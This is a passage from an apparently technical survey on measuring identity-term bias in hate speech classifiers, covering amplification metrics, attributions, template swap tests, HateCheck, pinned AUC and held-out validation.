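A neural network that reads words in context could do better by giving "gay" a high score next to an insult and a low score elsewhere. Dixon and colleagues' network could make such distinctions, but they explain that without enough data it has "no error signal" that would require them. Suppose every training comment with "gay" were toxic and contained an insult. Flagging "gay" and flagging the insult would then give the same predictions on those comments, so training would not favor the second rule. Only harmless comments with "gay" distinguish the two rules. Dixon and colleagues had about 270 of them, or 0.2% of the training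 set, so a model could get every one wrong and lose only 0.2 percentage points of accuracy.

In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (2020), Kennedy, Jin and colleagues compared a logistic regression, which ignores word order, with BERT, which reads words in context. They trained both on posts from Gab and tested them on 12,500 *New York Times* articles containing terms such as "muslim", "gay" and "women". They assumed the articles contained no hate speech, except in quotations. The logistic regression flagged 24% of the articles as hate speech and BERT flagged 22%. BERT flagged one passage with the claim that for many Africans "the most threatening kind of ethnic hatred is black against black".

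When trained on Stormfront sentences and run on a smaller set of 5,000 articles, the logistic regression flagged 33% and BERT only 8%. Using context therefore made a large difference with the Stormfront training set but almost none with the other one. Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, repeated the BERT experiments and got similar results for Stormfront (8%) and worse ones for Gab (30%).

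### Defining bias amplification

The usual definition comes from image recognition. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, trained a model to name the activity in a photograph and the person doing it. For each activity, they calculated a bias score:

bias towards women = images with a woman doing it ÷ images with a woman or a man doing it

They then compared the score in the training data with the score in the model's predictions for new images. If a gender accounts for more than half of an activity's training images, a larger share in the predictions counts as amplification. In their example, the score for cooking rises from 0.66 to 0.84. The average rise across 212 activities was 0.05.

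*Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) identifies three faults in this measure. It considers only positive associations. It also ignores how common each group is. In one image collection with about 2.5 times as many men as women, 56% of the people pictured with ovens were men. The measure therefore treated ovens as male, although men made up a smaller share of people there than in the whole collection. Finally, it mixes two kinds of error, since a model might predict "cooking" because the image shows a woman or predict "woman" because the image shows a kitchen.

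Their corrected measure handles the two directions separately. A hate speech detector predicts the label but not the group, so only one direction applies. For a single identity term, it is

amplification = P(predicted toxic | term) − P(toxic | term), with the sign reversed if the term's lift is 1 or less

The value is positive when the model strengthens the association in the data and negative when it weakens it. The one-word model with a 50% threshold scores +42 percentage points for "gay" and −19 for "Muslim". The average, about +12, doesn't show that the two terms moved in opposite directions, which is why Wang and Russakovsky suggest reporting each pair separately.

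They also confirmed that measured amplification depends heavily on the threshold. One of Zhao and colleagues' models labeled 75.6% of images as showing men, when the true figure was 71.2%. Choosing a threshold that made the proportions match reduced the original amplification score from 0.040 to 0.001, without retraining the model. The scores also vary between equally accurate training runs, so a single run is weak evidence.

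Later work found problems with the corrected measure too. *DPA* (2024) used simulations to show that it stays at zero whenever the training data is balanced, however biased the predictions become. With two groups, a rise for one and an equal fall for the other cancel out. *OxonFair* (2024), a software toolkit, points out that minimizing the score produces a model with the opposite bias. For example, a detector could get a negative score by missing much of the abuse that contains "gay". The toolkit instead minimizes the size of the change in either direction.

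The measure also takes the labels as correct, so a model that copies the annotators' mistakes perfectly has an amplification of zero.

### Measurements on hate speech data

Few studies apply this measure to hate speech, and some that seem to do so measure something else. Elsafoury, Katsigiannis and Ramzan (2023), in *On Bias and Fairness in NLP*, report a strong link between "overamplification bias" and unfair toxicity classifiers. But they measure this bias as the difference in the number of training comments about two groups, without using the model's predictions. Its correlation with the gap in false positive rates was 0.99 for one model, 0.79 for another and −0.01 for a third. With only a few data points, none of these correlations was statistically significant.

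In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) trained RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on Founta and colleagues' tweets, with the hateful and abusive labels merged into "toxic". Inoffensive minority terms such as "gay", "female" and "Muslim" had a correlation of only 0.04 with the toxic label, partly because they occur in only about 4% of the tweets. As a rough estimate, this correlation means that 47% of the tweets with these terms were toxic, compared with 37% of all tweets.

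The classifier wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless tweets containing these identity terms. Its published accuracy and F1 score imply a false positive rate of about 5% for harmless tweets in general, so the terms roughly doubled the rate. If the test tweets had the same mix of labels as the rest, the classifier labeled about 48% of the tweets with identity terms toxic, almost exactly the true share. By this estimate, there was hardly any amplification, because the classifier missed nearly as many toxic tweets with the terms as it wrongly flagged harmless ones. A detector can therefore have a low amplification score and still treat harmless mentions unfairly.

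Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, measured inheritance more directly. They trained RoBERTa on the Wikipedia comments and compared its errors across 50 identity terms. A 10% increase in the prevalence of toxic mentions of a term went with a 6.3% increase in its false positive rate, after they controlled for the term's frequency and the length of the toxic comments. They also measured how negatively the model completed sentences about each group before this training. A large increase in that negativity, about one standard deviation, went with a 3.7% increase in false positives. So the labeled data explained more of the errors than the model's earlier training did. (The formula printed for the false positive measure actually describes missed toxic comments, presumably by mistake.)

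But a weaker association in the data doesn't guarantee fewer false positives. Zhou and colleagues also trained classifiers on different thirds of the tweets. In the third that was easiest to classify, identity terms had a correlation of 0.08 with toxicity, nearly twice that in the full data, yet the classifier trained on it wrongly flagged only 6% of harmless tweets that contained the terms.

Showing that a classifier associates an identity term with toxicity is easier than showing that it exaggerates the association. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) used Perspective API to score text written by a language model. "Gay" appeared in 4.1% of the texts that scored above 0.5 and 0.7% of all the texts, making it about six times as common in the high-scoring texts. The researchers then retrained the language model on data with toxic text removed, and "gay" appeared in 30.2% of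 the texts that still scored above 0.5. One of them read 50 texts and judged 32% to be false positives and another 34% to be unclear. Without human labels for all the texts, nobody can tell how much of the sixfold difference came from the classifier's errors.

### Testing a word alone

When a classifier wrongly flags a sentence, the word that caused the error isn't always obvious. Badjatiya and colleagues report that Perspective API gave "that arab killed the plants" a hate score of 0.87 in August 2018. Either "arab" or "killed" could explain the score.

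Their solution is to give the classifier one word by itself. The word's score is the highest probability the classifier assigns to any label other than neutral, and the word counts as biased if its score exceeds a threshold, usually close to 0.5. They illustrate this with a classifier that gives "muslims" a hate probability of 0.81, but they don't present the figure as a measured result. This test needs no training data, so outsiders can use it on a commercial service. They recommend excluding words listed in a dictionary of abusive terms, because a slur should get a high score.

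The probe can miss words that contribute to errors but don't cause them on their own. With the naive Bayes classifier, "gay" scores 58% and "Muslim" scores 19%, so only "gay" passes the threshold, even though "Muslim" doubles the probability. Comparing each score with that of a neutral word such as "table" would reveal the increase. One-word texts are also unlike most of a neural network's training data, so a word's score alone may not reliably indicate how it affects the network's output in a sentence.

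### Separating a word from its context

Kennedy and colleagues used a method called sampling and occlusion (SOC), which keeps the word in a sentence but varies the words around it. It has four steps:

1. Take a sentence containing the word.
2. Replace the nearby words with alternatives from a language model.
3. Score the new sentence with the word present and again with the word masked.
4. Repeat with other replacements and average the differences.

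In symbols, the importance of a word w is

φ(w) = average of [s(sentence) − s(sentence with w masked)]

where s is the model's raw score for "hate" minus its raw score for "not hate". Masking "Muslims" in one hostile sentence would measure the combined effect of the name and the hostility. Changing the neighboring words reduces the influence of any particular combination, leaving an estimate of what the word contributes in general.

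They averaged these scores over the Gab test posts and ranked the words. About half of BERT's top 20 were slurs, but the list also included "jews", "islam", "homosexuality", "mexican" and "muslim". The classifier treated some ordinary group names as stronger evidence of hate than most insults. Other words on the list, including "niro", "nihon" and "nitrous", have no obvious connection with hate. BERT splits uncommon words into fragments, and these words may share a fragment with a racial slur. Averages for rare words can also be based on very few posts.

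### What an attribution can prove

An attribution is a score for how much a word contributed to a prediction. A high attribution for a group's name can be correct. In "I hate women", the word "women" should matter, because "I hate oranges" isn't hate speech.

Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, use two scores to measure a word's importance to a prediction. *Necessity* is how often the prediction changes when the word is replaced, and *sufficiency* is how often the prediction stays hateful when the word is kept but the others change. For a good detector, "women" should have high necessity and low sufficiency. To replace words, they used a language model trained only on neutral texts, because another model might surround "Muslims" with hostile words that a classifier would be right to flag.

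Six BERT classifiers were trained on three datasets. Sufficiency was measured on hateful sentences, and the classifiers were then tested on neutral or positive sentences such as "I live with two Muslims".

| Training data and label | "Women": sufficiency | Harmless sentences flagged | "Muslims": sufficiency | Harmless sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.29 | 2% | 0.81 | 78% |
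| Founta, abuse | 0.34 | 2% | 0.82 | 78% |
| Davidson, hate | 0.21 | 2% | 0.74 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.43 | 31% | 0.41 | 22% |
| Vidgen, hate | 0.71 | 36% | 0.88 | 82% |
| Vidgen, abuse | 0.64 | 42% | 0.88 | 96% |

Sufficiency on hateful sentences correlated closely with errors on harmless ones. In five of the six classifiers, "Muslims" was nearly enough for a hateful prediction, unlike in the Wikipedia calculation. The sentences are short and artificial, so these rates don't apply to ordinary posts.

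SHAP and LIME, two popular attribution methods that give each word a single score, did worse. SHAP gave "Muslims" almost the same importance in the two classifiers trained on Founta's and Davidson's abuse labels (0.39 and 0.37), though one flagged 78% of the harmless sentences and the other 22%. LIME gave the word a score of about zero in a classifier that flagged 78%, so a low attribution score doesn't show that a model is unbiased.

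Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested 16 variants of attribution methods on BERT, RoBERTa and three small language models. The best variants were good at identifying individual predictions that would change if the text named a different group. For BERT, one of the best methods was to remove a word and record the change in the score. But attributions were unreliable for choosing the fairest of several models. They also cite earlier work showing that a developer can train a model to give sensitive words low attributions while its predictions stay biased.

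Neither a classifier's errors nor an accurate attribution can show whether the association came from the choice of texts, the annotators or the model's earlier training. To find out, researchers have to change one of these and retrain the model. Attributions may be less informative for newer models that write out their reasoning before answering. The 2025 study left such models out because the attributions pointed mostly to that reasoning instead of the words in the post.

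## Tests that change only the identity term

The most direct way to find out whether a classifier relies on a group's name is to change only the name and compare the scores. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) did this with a toxicity classifier, which gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance.

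One pair of sentences shows that an error exists but not how common it is. To measure that, researchers generate thousands of sentences from templates with a blank for the group's name.

### Building a test set from templates

Dixon and colleagues wrote harmless templates, such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything", and toxic ones, such as "___ people are gross and universally terrible". They filled the blanks with about 50 identity terms to produce 77,000 sentences, or roughly 1,500 per term. Half of the sentences were toxic.

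In the Wikipedia training data, an estimated 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. In the test set, 50% of the sentences containing each identity term are toxic. Every term therefore has a lift of 1, and relying on the term doesn't help a classifier. The template also determines the label, so nobody has to annotate the sentences.

A single AUC for the whole test set would still not reveal the problem. Dixon and colleagues' original model scored 0.952 on the templates, almost as high as on ordinary held-out comments, so they looked at each term separately.

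### Equality differences

For each term, Dixon and colleagues calculated how far its error rates were from the overall rates, and then added up the distances:

- false positive equality difference (FPED) = sum over all terms of |overall FPR − FPR for the term|
- false negative equality difference (FNED) = sum over all terms of |overall FNR − FNR for the term|

Both depend on the threshold for flagging. They used the score at which the two error rates were equal on ordinary comments.

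Suppose a test set has only three terms, each in 100 harmless and 100 toxic sentences, and a classifier makes these errors:

| Term | Harmless sentences flagged | Toxic sentences missed |
|---|---|---|
| gay | 40% | 5% |
| Muslim | 15% | 10% |
| American | 5% | 15% |
| Overall | 20% | 10% |

The FPED is 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.40, and the FNED is 0.05 + 0 + 0.05 = 0.10.

A classifier that flagged half of the harmless sentences for every term would get a perfect FPED of zero, because FPED measures only how much the false positive rate differs between terms. The sum also grows with the number of terms, and it doesn't show which terms have the higher error rates.

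Dixon and colleagues report an FPED of 74.13 and an FNED of 36.73 for their original model. With about 50 terms, neither sum could exceed 50 in a single test. They trained the model ten times, so the figures are probably totals for all ten runs. If so, a term's false positive rate differed from the overall rate by about 15 percentage points on average, and its false negative rate by about 7 points.

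### The same gender test on two Twitter datasets

Park and colleagues adapted the method to gender. They generated 576 pairs of sentences (1,152 in total), with the sentences in each pair differing only in the gendered term, such as "man" or "woman". Half of the vocabulary was offensive ("filthy", "idiotic") and half was not ("great", "nice"). Because the two groups are the same size, the overall false positive rate is halfway between their rates, so the FPED equals the difference between those two rates.

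They trained classifiers on two datasets. One had about 18,000 tweets, a third of them sexist, from the collection Waseem and Hovy had started with searches such as "feminazi". The other had 60,000 tweets from Founta and colleagues' dataset, 18.5% of them abusive or hateful. The study compared three neural networks: a CNN, which detects short patterns of words and keeps the strongest match; a GRU, which processes words in order; and a GRU with attention, which can give particular words extra weight. Each network started with either random word vectors or vectors already trained on a large body of text, such as word2vec vectors, which were trained on Google News.

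| Network | Word vectors | Sexist tweets: AUC on original test | AUC on templates | FPED | Abusive tweets: AUC on original test | AUC on templates | FPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | random | 0.881 | 0.572 | 0.249 | 0.926 | 0.893 | 0.045 |
| CNN | word2vec | 0.906 | 0.635 | 0.263 | 0.956 | 0.999 | 0.021 |
| GRU | random | 0.854 | 0.536 | 0.136 | 0.919 | 0.850 | 0.010 |
| GRU | word2vec | 0.887 | 0.633 | 0.254 | 0.952 | 0.997 | 0.037 |
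| GRU with attention | random | 0.868 | 0.586 | 0.219 | 0.927 | 0.914 | 0.039 |
| GRU with attention | word2vec | 0.890 | 0.631 | 0.306 | 0.955 | 0.999 | 0.026 |

The CNN with word2vec had an AUC of 0.906 on the original sexist tweets but only 0.635 on the templates, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Its false positive rates for the two genders differed by 26 percentage points. In every experiment, the bias was towards female terms. For classifiers trained on the abusive tweets, the gap never exceeded 5 points.

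Some of the drop from 0.906 to 0.635 may come from the test itself. Waseem and Hovy's labels are about sexism, but the test treats any offensive sentence as positive. A sexism detector could reasonably pass the insult "You are a stupid man" and score "You are a stupid woman" higher, so part of the gender gap in missed abuse (an FNED of 0.305 for the same network) may be legitimate. The false positive gap is better evidence of bias, because a harmless sentence should pass whichever gender it names.

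Park and colleagues attribute the better results on Founta and colleagues' tweets to the dataset's size, balance of labels and systematic collection. The test was also easy for classifiers trained on these tweets, since the tweets are full of explicit insults like the ones in the templates. A small gender gap also doesn't rule out other associations in a dataset. Balkır and colleagues trained classifiers on the same tweets and found that they rarely flagged harmless sentences about women but flagged most of the harmless ones about Muslims.

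Pre-trained word vectors improved accuracy on both datasets but usually widened the gender gap on the sexist tweets. For the plain GRU, the FPED rose from 0.136 to 0.254. However, the GRU with random vectors had an AUC of only 0.536 on the templates, so its gap was small partly because it classified them little better than chance. Park and colleagues also found that the CNN and the attention network tended to have larger false positive gaps than the plain GRU, presumably because models that pick out informative words also pick out "woman". With word2vec, the CNN's gap differed from the GRU's by less than one point.

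### Pinned AUC

Equality differences describe a classifier at only one threshold, but websites often use its scores directly, for example to sort comments for review. Dixon and colleagues therefore wanted a measure that needs no threshold.

A separate AUC for each identity term can miss a model that scores comments with one term too high. In a hypothetical example, a model gives inflated scores to all comments containing "short", whether or not they are toxic. The toxic ones still usually score above the harmless ones, so the AUC is 0.93, the same as for comments with "tall" or "average". The problem appears only when comments with "short" are ranked together with other comments.

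*Pinned AUC* ranks texts containing the term together with texts from the whole test set. It is the AUC of a mixture of equally large samples from each. In the imagined case it is 0.84 for "tall" and "average" and 0.79 for "short".

Two years later the same team showed that pinned AUC can hide bias. In *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) deleted half of the harmless sentences containing "gay" from the template test set and retested an early version of Perspective's toxicity model. Its pinned AUC for "gay" rose from 0.87 to 0.91, although the model had not changed.

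The reason is that pinned AUC is a weighted average of four separate AUCs, one for each way of pairing a harmless text with a toxic one. The weight of each is its share of the pairs, so it depends on how many harmless and toxic texts contain the term. For "gay", the weights work out as follows (the first AUC is inferred from the pinned value of 0.87):

| Harmless text | Toxic text | AUC | Weight before deletion | Weight after |
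|---|---|---|---|---|
| from the whole set | from the whole set | 0.93 | 25% | 26% |
| with "gay" | with "gay" | 0.98 | 25% | 23% |
| with "gay" | from the whole set | 0.57 | 25% | 17% |
| from the whole set | with "gay" | 1.00 | 25% | 34% |

The bias appears in the third row, which compares harmless sentences about gay people with toxic sentences about anyone. Deleting harmless sentences with "gay" reduces that row's weight and raises the average to about 0.90, close to the reported figure. Templates can keep the labels balanced, but in real comments the terms with the strongest bias tend to have the fewest harmless examples, so pinned AUC tends to understate the bias for those terms.

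### The measures that replaced it

*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) proposed reporting the last three rows separately. In the paper, "positive" means toxic, "subgroup" means the texts that mention the identity, and "background" means the rest.

- **Subgroup AUC** compares harmless and toxic texts within the subgroup. A low value means that the model can't tell them apart.
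- **BPSN AUC** (background positive, subgroup negative) compares harmless texts from the subgroup with toxic texts from the background. A low value means that false positives are likely.
- **BNSP AUC** (background negative, subgroup positive) compares toxic texts from the subgroup with harmless texts from the background. A low value means that missed toxicity is likely.

Subgroup AUC and BPSN AUC each use a single kind of pair, so the mix of labels doesn't affect them. On the template sentences, the early Perspective model had a BPSN AUC of 0.43 for "homosexual", 0.57 for "gay" and 0.67 for "lesbian". The value below 0.5 means that a harmless sentence with "homosexual" usually scored higher than a toxic sentence about another group. The subgroup AUC for "homosexual" was 0.98, so the model could distinguish insults from harmless remarks about gay people, but it scored both too high. A later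 version, retrained to reduce the bias, reached a BPSN AUC of 0.91 for "homosexual".

A shift in scores can be too small to put harmless texts above toxic ones. To detect these shifts, Borkan and colleagues added the average equality gap. For harmless texts, it is

gap = P(a subgroup text scores higher than a background text) − ½

and they calculate another for toxic texts. It ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, and zero is ideal. For harmless sentences, the early model's gap was 0.50 for "homosexual", the maximum, and −0.26 for "straight". It was also 0.37 for "heterosexual" and 0.35 for "bisexual", although their BPSN AUCs were 0.96 and 0.97.

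The high scores for "heterosexual" and "bisexual" are surprising, because both words were rarer in toxic Wikipedia comments than in comments overall. If the Perspective model learned from similar data, their counts don't explain these scores. The model may have extended its association between "homosexual" and toxicity to words that occur in similar contexts. A swap test can find an error like this, which nobody would predict from a table of lifts.

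### From templates to real comments

Borkan and colleagues then applied their measures to 1.8 million real comments. Annotators had labeled about 450,000 of these for the identities mentioned, and they could recognize references that a word list would miss, such as "people who do not believe in any god". Overall, 8% of the comments were toxic, compared with 28% of those that mentioned gay people and 14% of those that mentioned women.

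The real comments showed more bias than the templates. The groups with the worst results were similar in both, which supports using templates to find them. The bias towards scoring comments as toxic was strongest for comments about Black, gay and Jewish people, and weakest for those about men, Christians and Asian people. The early Perspective model did especially badly on comments under 100 characters. For short comments about gay people, the scores of toxic and harmless comments overlapped almost entirely.

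But no one swapped the names in these comments. Comments about Black people differ from comments about Christians in subject, tone and the disputes they come from, and any of these differences could make them harder to classify. Human labels also contain mistakes, while a template's label is nearly certain to be correct. The results measure how well the model handles discussion of each group, and the names may explain only part of the difference between groups.

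### HateCheck

Dixon and colleagues' templates are blunt, and a classifier could pass them just by recognizing "hate" and "gross". HateCheck, the test suite by Röttger and colleagues, uses harder sentences. It has 3,728 cases in 29 functional tests, each aimed at one ability that a hate speech detector needs. Eighteen of the tests contain hateful sentences and 11 contain harmless ones, many of which share words with the hateful ones:

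| Test | Example | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit insult | "[Group] belong in a zoo." | hateful |
| Negated positive statement | "[Group] lives do not matter." | hateful |
| Negated hateful statement | "No [group] deserves to die." | harmless |
| Condemnation that quotes hate | "Statements like '[group] are scum' are deeply hurtful." | harmless |
| Abuse of a group that isn't protected | "Artists are parasites to our society." | harmless |

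Most of the cases come from templates filled with the names of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five annotators checked each case. The tests are separate, so a developer can see whether a classifier fails on negation, on quotation or on one group's name.

In the results published in 2021, some classifiers, chiefly those that Röttger and colleagues had trained on academic datasets, made more errors on cases about women than on cases about most other groups. Sentences that differed only in the target group thus got different results. According to *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), the problem is smaller in recent language models, but at least some of them still change their answers on hateful templates when the group changes.

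Templates don't always carry over to other languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* leaves out the tests for reclaimed slurs and for harmless words that look like slurs, because most of its languages have no direct equivalents.

### Seven versions of the same sentence

Jin and colleagues used HateCheck to isolate the effect of the group's name. They selected the 333 templates that come in exactly seven versions, one per group, and left out any with slurs specific to one group. They subtracted the median of the seven scores from each version's score, then averaged the differences for each group.

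They tested five classifiers: HateBERT, a BERT model trained further on posts from banned Reddit communities; ToxDect-roberta, which Zhou and colleagues designed to reduce bias; Perspective's "identity attack" score; and two sizes of Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier built on one of Meta's language models. All five gave higher scores to sentences about gay people, Black people and Muslims, and lower scores to those about women and disabled people. The largest shift, 34 percentage points for Black people, was in ToxDect-roberta. The larger Llama Guard model had smaller shifts than the smaller one.

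These shifts are relative to the other groups. A negative value for women means that "women" produces a lower score than most of the other group names do. The word may still raise the score compared with a sentence that names no group.

To see what this does to detection, Jin and colleagues turned to a set of more natural sentences written by GPT-3.5. The table gives the share of hateful sentences that each classifier caught:

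| Classifier | Women | Disabled people | Immigrants | Trans people | Gay people | Black people | Muslims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateBERT | 59% | 61% | 76% | 78% | 87% | 86% | 85% |
| ToxDect-roberta | 25% | 23% | 36% | 35% | 81% | 96% | 97% |
| Perspective | 62% | 55% | 58% | 85% | 95% | 97% | 95% |
| Llama Guard 3 (small) | 79% | 76% | 81% | 83% | 97% | 94% | 95% |
| Llama Guard 3 (large) | 83% | 93% | 79% | 95% | 99% | 98% | 99% |

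ToxDect-roberta detected nearly all of the hate against Muslims but a quarter of the hate against women. Using identity terms as a proxy therefore produces false positives for groups whose names the classifier associates with hate and leaves other groups less protected. However, the sentences about each group were different, so the names can't account for the whole gap.

These results differ from those of Park and colleagues, whose classifiers flagged female terms too readily, probably because the training data differed. Their biased classifiers were trained on a dataset in which "women" was one of the most common words under the sexist label. ToxDect-roberta was trained on Founta and colleagues' tweets, where Park and colleagues had found almost no gender gap.

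#### Emotion and stereotypes

Jin and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to name the main emotion that each sentence expressed towards the group. Classifiers made few errors on harmless sentences with a positive emotion, and HateBERT classified 91% of them correctly. On harmless sentences with a negative emotion, such as sadness or disapproval, HateBERT's accuracy fell to 32% and ToxDect-roberta's to 48%, while Perspective's was 83% and the larger Llama Guard's was 94%. Many people condemn hate angrily, so a classifier that confuses anger with hate will flag what they write, whichever group they name.

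Accuracy also varied with the strength of the stereotype in a sentence. Jin and colleagues sorted the sentences into ten clusters by their ratings for warmth and competence. Perspective was most accurate on clusters with extreme ratings, positive or negative, and least accurate on those near the middle. The other classifiers showed a similar pattern. One explanation is that classifiers recognize blatant stereotypes and miss mild ones. Another is that sentences near the middle are vaguer, so people might also find them harder to judge. With only ten clusters and ratings produced by a program, the results can't distinguish between these explanations.

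### How much depends on the wording

Template sentences are short and simple, and their creators seldom explain why they chose a particular phrasing. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) tested whether phrasing affects measured bias. They took five templates from a later version of Dixon and colleagues' set and wrote 43 variations. For example, they changed "[Name] is a [adjective] [identity]" to "[Name] can be described as a [adjective] [identity]". They measured the bias of a RoBERTa model trained on Wikipedia comments.

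The false positive equality difference (FPED) fell by 25%, from 7.69 to 5.78, and the false negative equality difference (FNED) rose by 127%, from 1.22 to 2.77. For the template "Being [identity] is [adjective]", the FPED fell by more than half. Developers who set a limit on these scores could therefore approve or reject the same model depending on how the templates are phrased.

The 127% looks large because the original FNED was small. After the rewording, false positives still varied more between terms than false negatives did, so the main conclusion held. The choice of template mattered even more than its wording. The original FPED was 19.2 for "You are a [adjective] [identity]" and 1.96 for the template with "I am" and "I hate". The total doesn't show this difference, because one template produced 72,000 of the roughly 76,000 sentences. Seshadri and colleagues recommend larger and more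 varied sets of templates. Their results are a good reason to distrust the exact size of a bias measured with a few templates, but not to dismiss a case like "Some people are gay", where the error is obvious.

### Swaps that change the meaning

A swap test is valid only if the correct label stays the same when the identity term changes, which isn't always true. Garg and colleagues call pairs where it changes *asymmetric counterfactuals* and give the example of "That's so gay" and "That's so straight". Only "gay" is a common insult, so a classifier should score the two sentences differently.

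They expect asymmetry to be rarer when the original text is harmless. If a toxic comment relies on a stereotype of one group, most swaps will make it harmless or meaningless. A harmless comment usually stays harmless unless the new name completes a stereotype. They therefore focus on harmless comments, where the identity proxy also does the most obvious damage.

In *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2021) tried to filter out bad swaps automatically. A sentence telling Mexicans to go back to their countries is still hateful if "Mexicans" is replaced with "Hispanics", but it makes little sense with "women". Their method uses GPT-2, an early language model, to estimate how probable each version is, and keeps a swap only if the new sentence is at least as probable as the original.

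To check the method, the researchers took 500 Gab posts in which GPT-2 had rated the original name most probable, and hid the name. Three of them picked the right name from four options 75% of the time, so these posts contained clues to their target. In another check, they chose the better of two swaps for a sentence and agreed with GPT-2 on 63% of the items. Guessing would give 50%, so the filter is better than chance but not reliable.

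Filtering out swaps that GPT-2 finds improbable can discard useful tests. GPT-2 might assign a much lower probability to "Buddhists condemned the bombing" than to the same sentence with "Muslims", because it has learned the association that the test is meant to detect. Both sentences are harmless, so a classifier should label neither as hateful. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) uses a language model to write the swaps and lets it change other words so that the sentence makes sense. This makes the sentences more natural, but a change in the classifier's score could then come from the other words.

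### When the measures disagree

Garg and colleagues explain how a classifier can do well on real comments about every group and still fail a swap test. Suppose two names never occur in the same contexts, and a classifier is right about every comment that people write. Its error rates are zero for both groups, but it may be wrong whenever someone puts one name into the other's context. Conversely, a classifier that ignores names passes every swap test, but it may be accurate in the contexts typical of one group and inaccurate in those typical of the other.

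Sun, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Static Embeddings for Hate Speech Detection*, argue that synthetic sentences fail to capture real-world bias. They used real posts to measure how often classifiers wrongly flagged posts by authors from each group and how often they missed hate aimed at each group. They also measured bias in the word vectors that the classifiers started from. FastText's vectors looked the most biased by two measures of stereotypes and the least biased by a measure of positive and negative associations. They compared two methods for correcting the vectors. One tended to do better on the measure for authors and the other on the measure for targets, although few of the differences between groups were statistically significant.

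Their results don't show that swap tests are wrong, since the group a person belongs to is separate from the groups a post mentions. A woman's post, for example, may not mention women. Real posts by or about different groups also differ in many ways besides the group, a problem that templates avoid.

Some of the disagreement comes only from how the measures are calculated. Czarnowska (2021), in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, surveyed 146 papers, reduced their measures to three general formulas and traced the differences in results to the settings that each measure uses. One setting is what a group is compared with. In the example with "gay", "Muslim" and "American", the false positive rates were 40%, 15% and 5%. The distances from the overall rate add up to 0.40, the distances from the rate for "American" add up to 0.45, and the gaps between pairs of terms average 0.23.

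## Whether the associations hold on data the model has not seen

Swap tests mostly use sentences that researchers made up. Researchers can also take real texts that played no part in finding an association or training a model, and check whether the association is still there. They can ask three separate questions about these texts:

- Does the phrase still go with the label in a held-out part of the same dataset?
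- Does it go with the label in a different dataset?
- Does a model that relies on the phrase still predict well?

An association can hold on some unseen data but not on others. In Waseem and Hovy's tweets, "football" would be associated with the sexist label in any held-out part, but there is no reason to expect the same in other datasets. "Jews" is associated with the hateful label in several datasets, yet models trained on them wrongly flag many harmless posts that contain such words.

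### Why the top of a word list shrinks on fresh data

When thousands of words are ranked by hateful share, those at the top are there partly by chance. A word's hateful share in a sample is its true share plus some error, and the top words tend to have positive errors. In new texts the error is as likely to be negative as positive, so their shares usually fall. *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) describes the general problem, also called regression to the mean, that the largest of many estimates are likely to be substantially too high.

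Suppose 10% of all texts are hateful, and 1,000 words unrelated to hate each occur in 20 texts. By chance, about 11 of these words will occur in six or more hateful texts, so at least 30% of the texts containing each word will be hateful, a lift of at least 3. In a new sample, on average only about 10% of the texts containing those 11 words will be hateful.

Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, found odd results of this kind in published lists of political vocabulary. One list had "meth" as the most Republican word, and another had "motorway" as a Labour word. Monroe et al. blame methods that ignore sampling variation and recommend shrinkage, which pulls extreme estimates towards the average, much as smoothing does.

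*Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of the same bias in randomized experiments, found that it is largest when samples are small, the data are noisy and the candidates are nearly tied. When one candidate is clearly ahead, the uncorrected estimate is often more accurate than the corrected one. This suggests that the estimated toxic share of 58% for "gay" in the Wikipedia comments would hardly shrink, since it comes from about 640 comments and has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The figure for "bisexual" depends on roughly one toxic comment and could change completely.

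### Selecting on one half and estimating on the other

The usual solution is to choose the phrases on one set of texts and measure them on another. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) sets out such a procedure for social scientists who discover categories in texts and then use them to estimate effects. Its main rule is that the researcher may explore the first set freely but must use the second set only once. Adapted to phrases and labels, the procedure has six steps:

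1. Remove duplicate texts. Ramponi and Tonelli removed 10,911 duplicates from Founta and colleagues' tweets, some of which had more than 100 copies. If copies of a tweet land in both halves, the halves will agree more than they should.
2. Divide the texts at random into two halves with the same share of hateful texts.
3. Choose the phrases using only the first half. Decisions about minimum counts and spelling variants belong here too.
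4. In the second half, calculate each chosen phrase's hateful share and lift, with a confidence interval.
5. Correct for the number of phrases chosen.
6. Report every chosen phrase, including those whose association disappeared.

Splitting the data makes the correction for multiple comparisons much milder. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words at once, so a word needed a z-score of about 5 to be significant. A researcher who tests 20 phrases on the second half needs a z-score of only about 3.3 at the same 1% error rate.

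Splitting the data makes estimates less precise: with half as many texts, confidence intervals are about 1.4 times as wide. *Valuing Winners* found that splitting brought the bias close to zero but reduced the effective sample size. Cross-fitting, in which the two halves also swap roles, uses all the data and had a similarly small bias.

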